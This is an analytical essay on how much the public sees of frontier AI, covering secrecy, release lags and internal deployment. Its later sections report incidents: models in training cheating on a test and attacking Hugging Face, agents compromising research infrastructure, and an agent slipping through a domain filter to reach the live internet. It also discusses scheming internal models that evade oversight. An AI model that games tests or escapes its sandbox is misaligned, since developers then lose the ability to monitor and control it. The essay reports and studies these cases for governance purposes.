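The leading laboratories discussed secrecy years before they had anything to keep secret. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that in May 2015 Altman asked Elon Musk about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the secret project that built the atomic bomb. Altman thought that nobody could stop AI's development, that someone other than Google should develop it first, and that the technology should somehow belong to the world. But OpenAI, which he and Musk founded that December, praised openness at first.

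The founders did not expect the openness to last. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) published these lines to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a strong reason to choose lines that helped its case. A court exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) includes Sutskever's reasons. He was concerned about a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. If safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. In the meantime, he thought sharing was useful for recruiting staff.

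Hassabis wrote to Musk on the same day that making AI open-source might be very dangerous. The heads of two rival laboratories therefore had similar doubts about openness, and both cited safety. OpenAI said publicly in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less.

These documents are about sharing science and code, which a company can withhold while still letting people use the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But Sutskever wrote of people benefiting after AI was built, and in 2016 few researchers imagined that an unfinished AI would be useful. Under that plan, the public would have seen early game-playing research, then less and less, and finally the finished system.

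Altman later described this as an option OpenAI had turned down. In 2023 he told a reporter that the company could have kept working in its own building for five more years and come out with something "jaw-dropping". According to The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), he found the shock to an unprepared public "deeply unpleasant to imagine". The magazine summarized his view of ChatGPT as a way of "serving notice".

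His account makes the release sound more deliberate than it was, since OpenAI's staff expected little from what they called a research release. It is better evidence that he thought OpenAI could have kept its work private for five years. On METR's figures for models released since 2023, the length of task that the best models can complete would double about 14 times in that period. But OpenAI could hardly have paid for progress at that rate without customers, so its models would probably have improved less over five years of private work.

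The need for money is a general obstacle to secrecy. OpenAI says its work on a Dota-playing agent in 2017 showed it would need far more computing power than it had imagined. That July, Sutskever told Musk that spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially every year, but that AGI should ultimately be possible with less than $10 billion in hardware. OpenAI had to raise such sums from investors, who would have wanted to see results. Google could have paid from its own profits and told the public nothing. An agent developed in secret was therefore most likely to come from a very rich company or a government.

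### What governments did after AlphaGo

Public game-playing agents did alarm governments. Within days of Lee's defeat by AlphaGo, President Park Geun-hye of South Korea announced that the country would invest about $860 million in AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her as saying that Korean society was "ironically lucky", because it had learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. A research institute was reportedly already in preparation, and the match sped it up. Park's reasoning is very close to the early-warning argument, but she gave it six years before ChatGPT and in response to the kind of agent that is supposed to give no warning.

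China's response was larger, though its causes are harder to establish. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology policy, calls the 2016 match a watershed because broadcasters showed it throughout the country. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reports that the authorities blocked live coverage when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in China in May 2017. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Quartz reported that two professors who had advised the government on AI said the Go defeats had influenced the plan. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) adds that the professors called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

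Ding, Quartz and Axios all drew on the same *New York Times* report, so the often-repeated link between AlphaGo and the plan rests largely on two unnamed professors. Much of the plan also had earlier roots. China had begun an "Internet Plus" initiative in 2015, which it soon tied to AI, and had made AI one of 69 major tasks in a 2016 industrial plan. A month before the State Council issued the plan, the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) attributes the plan to China's tradition of central planning and a science ministry's wish to stay relevant, and doesn't mention Go. AlphaGo may have made China's plan more urgent and prominent when it was already under way, as ChatGPT did with the EU's AI Act.

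Both governments concluded mainly that they needed more AI. South Korea planned to give most of its money to industry, which dismayed a machine-learning professor who spoke to *Nature*. The Chinese plan called for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and for laws and ethical standards. Creemers and colleagues thought this unusually far-sighted. But the plan's numerical targets were economic, including an industry worth about $150 billion a year by 2030. A warning that makes governments race each other can bring the danger sooner.

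Technology only partly explains the contrast with 2023, when governments set up safety institutes. AI was much weaker in 2016, and its most eminent researchers had not yet signed a statement about extinction. It also mattered how many people understood the match. Hassabis observes that Go has a high intellectual standing in Asia, and the governments that responded most visibly were in countries where millions of people could appreciate the significance of Lee's defeat. Americans and Europeans could also watch, but few of them knew the game. Far more people can understand what a chatbot does, because it writes in their own language.

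Commercial incentives are another reason to doubt that agents would have stayed hidden. An agent that could run a warehouse or manage a portfolio would be valuable, so its makers would want to sell it. Customers, competitors and journalists would then see what it could do. This argument is sound for agents that become useful well before they become dangerous, but it is weaker for agents that become useful late, because they might become dangerous soon after the first sale.

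A company might also keep the first useful agents for itself, or provide them only to specialists. Hassabis told Abram that DeepMind's AI had saved 30 per cent of the energy used to cool Google's own data centres, which the public would not notice. More than three million researchers use AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They have learned a good deal about what AI can do for biology, but they cannot learn from AlphaFold how an agent will behave when it pursues a goal.

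### The technology or the decision to release it

Before ChatGPT, several companies had language models that the public could not use. Google announced LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation, in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT. It became famous only in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that he believed it was sentient. Google denied this, and outsiders could not try the model to judge for themselves. Anthropic had a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back until March 2023, partly because it feared speeding up the race between companies.

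Hassabis confirmed in the Versolexis transcript that DeepMind and the other leading laboratories were experimenting with language models before ChatGPT. The builders were so aware of the flaws, such as made-up facts, that they did not realise how useful people would find the models anyway. He credited OpenAI with scaling up the technology and releasing it. The makers held their models back because they thought they were not good enough or worried about what a release would lead to, and nobody had planned to keep the public uninformed.

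LaMDA and AlphaGo show that how much the public learns about an AI depends on more than what kind of AI it is. For more than a year, the public learned little about Google's LaMDA beyond an announcement and a dispute over whether it was sentient, even though the model could talk. DeepMind showed AlphaGo in a public match that led a president to act within days, though the agent could only play Go. A good share of the credit for the warning of 2022 therefore belongs to OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, whatever its motives.

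The technology itself made such a decision likely. A language model is useful while still unreliable, so each laboratory that has one is tempted to release it, and one release is enough to alert the public. Suppose four laboratories each have a 30 per cent chance of releasing a model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one releases a model is 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). If each has only a 5 per cent chance, because its half-trained agent is of no use to customers, the figure is 19 per cent. Real laboratories watch one another, which strengthens the effect. Google and Anthropic both opened chatbots to the public within four months of ChatGPT.

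Ord comes closer to calling the situation lucky in his 80,000 Hours interview than in his 2024 talk. He says that people have been "gifted a relatively good situation" by the way the technology turned out, and that nobody steered towards it for the sake of safety. The situation is good, in his view, because language models learned about human values from text and are not agents by default. He also values public access, because anyone could use much the same model as its builders for $20 a month. But he treats that access as something companies can end, and he would like governments to require more openness about internal models. Such a requirement makes sense only if the visibility of AI depends on choices as well as on technology.

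### Three imagined histories

In the first alternative history, a rich company trains general agents and reveals nothing until it has finished. Progress might be slower than it has been since 2022, because no customers would be paying for it and other companies would not be rushing to catch up. Outsiders could still notice large purchases of chips, researchers who stop publishing, or an employee who talks, as Lemoine did about LaMDA. But most people would find these signs hard to interpret, as the scattered signals before Pearl Harbor were.

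The second history continues the one that began in 2016. Laboratories publish their methods and stage matches in increasingly complicated games, and perhaps later in simulated factories or battles. People see each victory, but few can tell how much closer it brings the agents to acting in the real world. DeepMind followed AlphaGo with a program that beat skilled players of *StarCraft II*, a game of simulated war. Abram told Hassabis that the videos of the engineers cheering had made her wonder what would happen if the war were real. A viewer can evidently draw the right lesson from a game, although most people who watch such videos will already be interested in AI.

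Hassabis described the third history to Abram as his ideal. The best scientists would work together in an organisation like CERN and make sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thought AGI might then take one or two decades longer. Meanwhile, researchers would build narrow systems like AlphaFold, for instance to cure cancer or find new sources of energy, so people would benefit before AGI arrived.

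The warning-time model gives a rough comparison. The table uses the earlier chatbot example, in which ability doubles every six months and danger is eight doublings away. The five years of secrecy come from Altman's remark and the extra ten years from Hassabis. The other figures are invented. All times are in months.

| History | What outsiders see | Doubling time | Total time to danger | Doublings left when outsiders notice | Delay before they see it | Warning time |
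|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Models they can use | 6 | 48 | 8 | 4 | 44 |
| Secret agents | Nothing for five years | 9 | 72 | 8 | 60 | 12 |
| Public game-players | Matches and papers | 9 | 72 | 5 | 6 | 39 |
| CERN-like programme | Reports and narrow tools | 21 | 168 | 4 | 12 | 72 |

Agents developed in secret do badly on warning time even though the table assumes they improve more slowly than chatbots. If their ability doubled every six months, as in the row for chatbots, the danger would arrive a year before the announcement. Public game-playing agents give a warning time within five months of that for chatbots, because their slower progress makes up for most of the delay in noticing. But if outsiders noticed with three doublings left instead of five, the warning would fall from 39 months to 21. The CERN-like programme gives the most warning, even though people notice it halfway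 through. With twenty extra years instead of ten, its warning would be 132 months.

In this comparison, the investment that chatbots attracted matters only because it shortened the warning. If chatbots could have existed without that investment, and ability had doubled every nine months instead of every six, they would have given 68 months of warning instead of 44. The true loss is probably less than those 24 months, because laboratories would have sought large sums anyway. OpenAI had concluded in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. But chatbots did draw the largest companies into the race that worried Ord.

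Hassabis told Abram that the world lost the chance to take the last steps towards AGI slowly and with scientific care when ChatGPT changed the industry. Companies are now in a "ferocious" commercial race, and the United States and China are also competing. But he welcomed the faster progress because of AI's good uses, and he saw two other benefits. Ordinary people can try something close to the best AI and get used to it in stages, when AGI might otherwise have arrived suddenly. Developers also learn about faults that their own tests miss when millions of people use a model.

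Two of the gains he lists bear directly on warning, but they conflict with the first. Trying AI in stages helps people prepare only if the stages are far enough apart, and faster progress brings them closer together. He did not say whether the positives outweighed the negatives, only that there were both and that he had to deal with the world as he found it. He had been a little more definite in October 2024, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*, when he said he would rather AI had stayed at "more of a scientific level". Hassabis runs one of the companies in the race and would have been an obvious candidate to lead the programme he describes, so he is not a disinterested judge of it. But his point about incremental steps is more credible because it favours his competitor's decision over his own preference.

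The slow programme was probably the least likely of the three. Altman wanted to get ahead of Google when he made his 2015 proposal, and in September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk about Musk's worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to Internal Tech Emails. People who feared one another that much would have struggled to share a laboratory, long before they had chatbots to compete over. Every government with the means to build AI would also have had to stop its companies from going faster on their own, which would have become harder each year as computing power got cheaper.

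The most likely alternative may be a mixture of the other two. DeepMind and OpenAI publicised their game-playing agents while the agents were harmless and helped recruitment, but both had reasons to say less as they got closer to AGI. The public would have seen spectacular matches for some years and then heard very little. Governments that took the matches seriously would still have been warned, as South Korea's was in 2016, but they would have been unable to follow the agents' progress when they most needed to know how much time was left.

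## How well public models still reveal what laboratories have

The public has always seen language models some months after their makers. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so when ChatGPT astonished people in November 2022, the company had had a much stronger model for three months. In late 2026, public models still show the general level of AI ability with a delay of only a few months. They show much less about skills that companies restrict, such as hacking, and very little about how models behave during training or when companies use them internally.

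### How long the public waits

Release lags are hard to measure because companies rarely say when a model first became able to do something. The table uses the best dates available for three cases.

| Model | Its maker had it by | The public could use it from | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| First version of Claude | Summer 2022 | March 2023 | 7 to 9 months |
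| Claude Mythos Preview, then Claude Fable 5 | April 2026 | June 2026 | At least 2 months |

The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it in April. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. OpenAI's Astra may have had a similar lag. OpenAI was training it in July 2026, and the news agency AFP reported that by October an engineer had used GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter to one of Napoleon's generals.

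In April 2026, Hassabis told Abram that everyone could use technology "perhaps only three to six months behind" what was in the laboratories, according to the Versolexis transcript. He is in a good position to know, at least about Google, but this was a passing remark, and the head of an AI company has some reason to present the gap as small. The dates in the table are roughly consistent with his estimate and give no sign that the lag has grown since 2022. However, the same lag now covers more progress, because METR's latest rate implies that time horizons grow about threefold in six months, compared with twofold at the long-run rate.

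A single release date can also be misleading, because a company can release a model but hold back some of its abilities. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 described safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. In November, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The public can therefore judge how well the model writes or programs, but has to rely on testers to learn how well it attacks computers. People may not be able to see hacking skills like these for themselves until somebody publishes an open-weight model that has them, which could take four to seven months, judging by AISI's figures.

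### Why companies hold models back

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that selected organisations could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Security concerns can also lead a company to restrict its own use of a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that on 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, as defined in the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI then required its researchers to run Astra only in its most secure computing environments, which delayed many planned experiments.

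Sometimes a company holds a model back because of how it behaves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. A few staff used it and saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company suspended access and built new tests from what it had learned. That caution was welcome, but it also meant that the public did not see those failures first-hand, as it had seen the Bing chatbot's threats in 2023.

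Companies also have selfish reasons to withhold models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that a company in a close race has a strong incentive to keep its most capable systems for work too valuable or too risky to share. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a model to protect people, to keep an advantage, or both.

A model that the public cannot use may still alert people. Few people ever tried Mythos Preview, yet governments did more about AI in the months after its announcement than they had since 2023. Hassabis told Axios that its power had surprised businesses and governments. They believed it was powerful because Anthropic announced it, selected organisations used it and AISI tested it. This kind of warning requires a company willing to announce what it has and testers whom officials trust.

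### When the best answers cost more

High prices can keep the public from using the strongest AI even when nothing is secret. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord said that the era of $20 access to the best models was over. That era had reminded him of Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke.

Ord reasons that a company using ten times as much computing power in pre-training pays most of the extra cost once. A reasoning model can reach a similar improvement by working longer on each question, but every answer then costs about ten times as much. OpenAI had already introduced a subscription at ten times the old price, and Ord expected more such tiers, each affordable to fewer people than the last.

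He worried most that a company might use a million times the usual computing power to run its own model on one important internal project, and get results that no customer had seen. This would be hard for outsiders to detect, since the project might use no more computing power than a million ordinary users. Laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation would not cover it either, because the extra computation comes after training.

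High prices could also help people prepare, but only if someone outside the company gets to see the system while it is still expensive. If an AI system with superhuman abilities first cost $10,000 an hour to run, it would change little at that price, and governments could pay to study it before it became cheap. Ord suggested that even at a million dollars an hour, it might be worth spending $6 million on a six-hour demonstration for the United Nations General Assembly. His interviewer, Wiblin, guessed that costs might fall by almost a factor of ten each year, which would bring $10,000 an hour down to about $10 in about three years. Ord warned that costs might stop falling well before that.

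OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices the company charges outside developers. One in ten used more than $7,000 worth. A $20 monthly subscription costs about 67 cents a day, so the median researcher was using around 900 times as much as that would pay for. Other companies can buy this much use, and some do, but very few members of the public will ever experience it.

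### Proofs from models nobody else can use

In early December 2026, three companies published mathematical results from models that the public could not use. On 2 December, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found a counterexample, and the company's researchers confirmed the argument. The same day, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4.

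Two days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. As GeekRadar explains, the model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

Proofs like these are unusually good evidence of what a hidden model can do. Computer programs checked the main arguments, so outsiders do not have to take the companies' word for them. But a proof shows only that the model can do at least this much. Outsiders cannot tell from it how many attempts failed, how much computing power the successful one took, or how the model behaves on other tasks. The companies also choose which results to publish.

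Anyone can judge a chatbot's reply to a question about their own work, but few people can appreciate these proofs. This puts the public in much the same position as most of AlphaGo's audience in 2016.

Competition encourages companies to publish mathematical results quickly. On 23 November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted on his blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. A laboratory that withheld such a proof would risk losing the credit to a rival. But a company that finds a better way to train AI gains more by using it quietly than by publishing it. The work that speeds up AI most is therefore the least likely to become public.

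### AI that helps to build the next AI

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explained why that hidden work matters. Their report comes from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first.

AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. If the company's best model can do part of their work, the company will produce a better model sooner. That model can then take over more of the work, so the leading company can extend its lead. At some point, it may prefer to use its best systems for research and release fewer of them. Stix and colleagues thought that some systems might never leave the company. Progress would then speed up while the public saw less of it, and both changes would shorten the warning.

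They describe two dangers. One is a scheming model, which secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a company used such a model for research, the model could gain access to more and more resources, perhaps while doing the work of the company's own safety researchers. The other danger comes from people, since a company with rapidly improving AI could gather enough power, unnoticed, to threaten democratic institutions.

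In April 2025 much of this was a forecast, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged how little anyone outside the companies knew about internal use. OpenAI's figures from September 2026 support a good part of the forecast. Before June, the company's AI agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day worked by a person. OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

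These figures show how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much faster its research is going. People still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output. Someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expected the supply of computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to hold research back, but it still thought the agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

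The other part of the forecast, that companies would release less, had not clearly come true by December 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models on general release that scored higher on Epoch's index than any earlier model. One likely reason they still release such models is that they need revenue. But the December proofs show that a company may have a better model than the best one it sells.

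The risks can differ even when the public and a company's staff use equally capable models. Kwon and Casper point out that AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, designed to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and give work to other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers. Someone who knew the public version well could therefore estimate the internal model's ability fairly accurately and still have little idea of the harm it could do.

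### Reinforcement learning and the pause at OpenAI

Language models have also become more like the game-playing agents of 2016, because companies now train them heavily with reinforcement learning inside the laboratory. Hassabis told Abram that models such as Gemini still needed some of the ideas behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero to search and plan better. The resemblance is only partial, since language models still begin with human writing and can talk about what they are doing. But outsiders see none of the reinforcement learning, which is the stage at which a model learns to act.

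In July 2026, OpenAI models at that stage attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while trying to cheat on a test, according to TechRadar. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

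A second incident led to a broader pause. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), on 20 September OpenAI was training an agent to search for information. The agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, not the live internet, but it found a gap in the system that filters domain names (website addresses) and reached a public chatbot service.

In arguing that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run. It then suspended all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October. Later that month, the company decided to keep its most advanced models off the internet during training, according to *OpenAI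 says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

People outside OpenAI learned about the September incident because the company disclosed it about a week later. ChatGPT's users had no way to notice it. The company that ran the other chatbot might have found an unusual visitor in its records, but probably would not have guessed what it was. OpenAI deserves credit for the disclosure, and a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards. Yet TechRadar reported in September that OpenAI had kept another incident undisclosed for weeks. OpenAI replied that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training, and said it would change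 its approach. Until such a standard exists, what the public hears will depend on which incidents companies detect and decide to disclose.

Announcements can also give the wrong idea of what a pause involves. OpenAI's September figures show that in the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. But researchers moved other models onto the idle machines, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. Someone who heard only that OpenAI had restricted Astra might have thought the company's research had slowed much more than it had. Outsiders could correct that impression because OpenAI published the numbers.

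### A voluntary measure of hidden progress

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a regular way to show how far a company's hidden models have advanced. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that companies report their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Suppose a passage has *N* words, and the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually came next at position *i*. Its perplexity is:

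perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki believes that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other training methods mainly put this intelligence to use. He therefore sees progress in prediction as the best guide to overall AI progress. He published some of OpenAI's internal measurements, although they would help competitors, because he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

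Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI and called perplexity a good candidate measure. He quoted a METR staff member who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for deciding how fast AI should advance, but thought it much better than counting computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a simple count would miss.

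Perplexity has a serious weakness as a warning because it describes a model before most of its reinforcement learning. That later training could make the model far better at hacking or at long tasks without changing the published figure. Comparing companies would also require everyone to test on the same text and ensure that no model had seen it in training. Perplexity could show that a much stronger model was on the way, but outsiders would still need tests of the finished model to know what it could do.

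### Laws that require disclosure

Three sets of rules from 2025 require companies to tell governments something about the models they use internally. The European Union published a Code of Practice in July on how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. California's governor signed SB 53 in September, and New York's RAISE Act became law in December. Kwon and Casper compared the rules as they stood in January 2026.

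| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a company do about internal use? | Assess the risks and send the state a confidential summary every quarter | The same | Assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release |
| How soon must it report incidents? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | It must report serious incidents even if it never releases the model |
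| When is a detailed report on a model due? | Before release to others | Before release to others | When the company puts the model on the market |
| What is left unclear? | How much internal use counts as "extensive" | The same | Which changes are large enough to require a new assessment |

Both state laws address loss of control directly. A large developer has to publish a plan that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It also has to review its assessments before it uses a new model extensively in-house. California protects employees who work on these risks if they report concerns, and requires companies to give them an anonymous way to do so. New York has no such protection, but it makes large developers register with the state and renew every two years, so officials at least know which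 companies to watch.

Kwon and Casper found three gaps. The first concerns which systems the rules cover. Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, so a company could keep calling a model an experiment after its staff had come to depend on it. In Europe, the AI Act's main duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal models are covered anyway, because a company that builds a model into a working system for its own use should count as having marketed it. They add that important boundaries of the Act remain untested.

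The rules also assume that a model stays much the same between assessments. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal model in January, then spends February training it a little more each day and connecting it to new tools. By March the model's abilities may be very different. If the company judged each change too small to matter, it would have nothing to report. Under all three sets of rules, the company largely decides which changes matter.

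Finally, officials cannot check what they are told. The two states receive summaries of a company's risk assessments but not the underlying test results. If a company keeps a model internal, European regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the federal government demand a model's code, training data and weights. But officials would first have to know that the model existed, and the bill's ban on releasing unapproved models would not apply to one that never left the company.

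Kwon and Casper contrast the AI rules with those in other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before trials begin. Their analysis of the AI rules relies on the legal texts, so it shows what a company could avoid disclosing, not that any company has done so. Regulators may also close some gaps by issuing guidance or asking good questions.

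OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is an early result of such rules. It uses the laws' thresholds for computing power, which might not capture the intensive internal use that worried Ord. OpenAI also keeps an older policy on severe risks, which can define a catastrophe differently, and readers need both documents to understand what the company has promised.

OpenAI has since asked for stricter rules than these, including a legal requirement that companies report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, adds that developers should have to document why a major run of reinforcement learning is safe before they continue it. This rule would apply at the stage when the agent got online, whereas the most detailed reports under existing rules are due only at release.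 OpenAI would benefit if its rivals had to bear the same costs, but that does not make the proposal a bad one.

Even full compliance with the state laws would not replace what people learned from ChatGPT. Voters, journalists and researchers can test a public model and argue about it, but only a few officials see a confidential summary, and they may be unable to discuss it. Outside reviewers who can see a company's unpublished evidence could help if they are free to publish their conclusions, as METR was in its October review of Anthropic.
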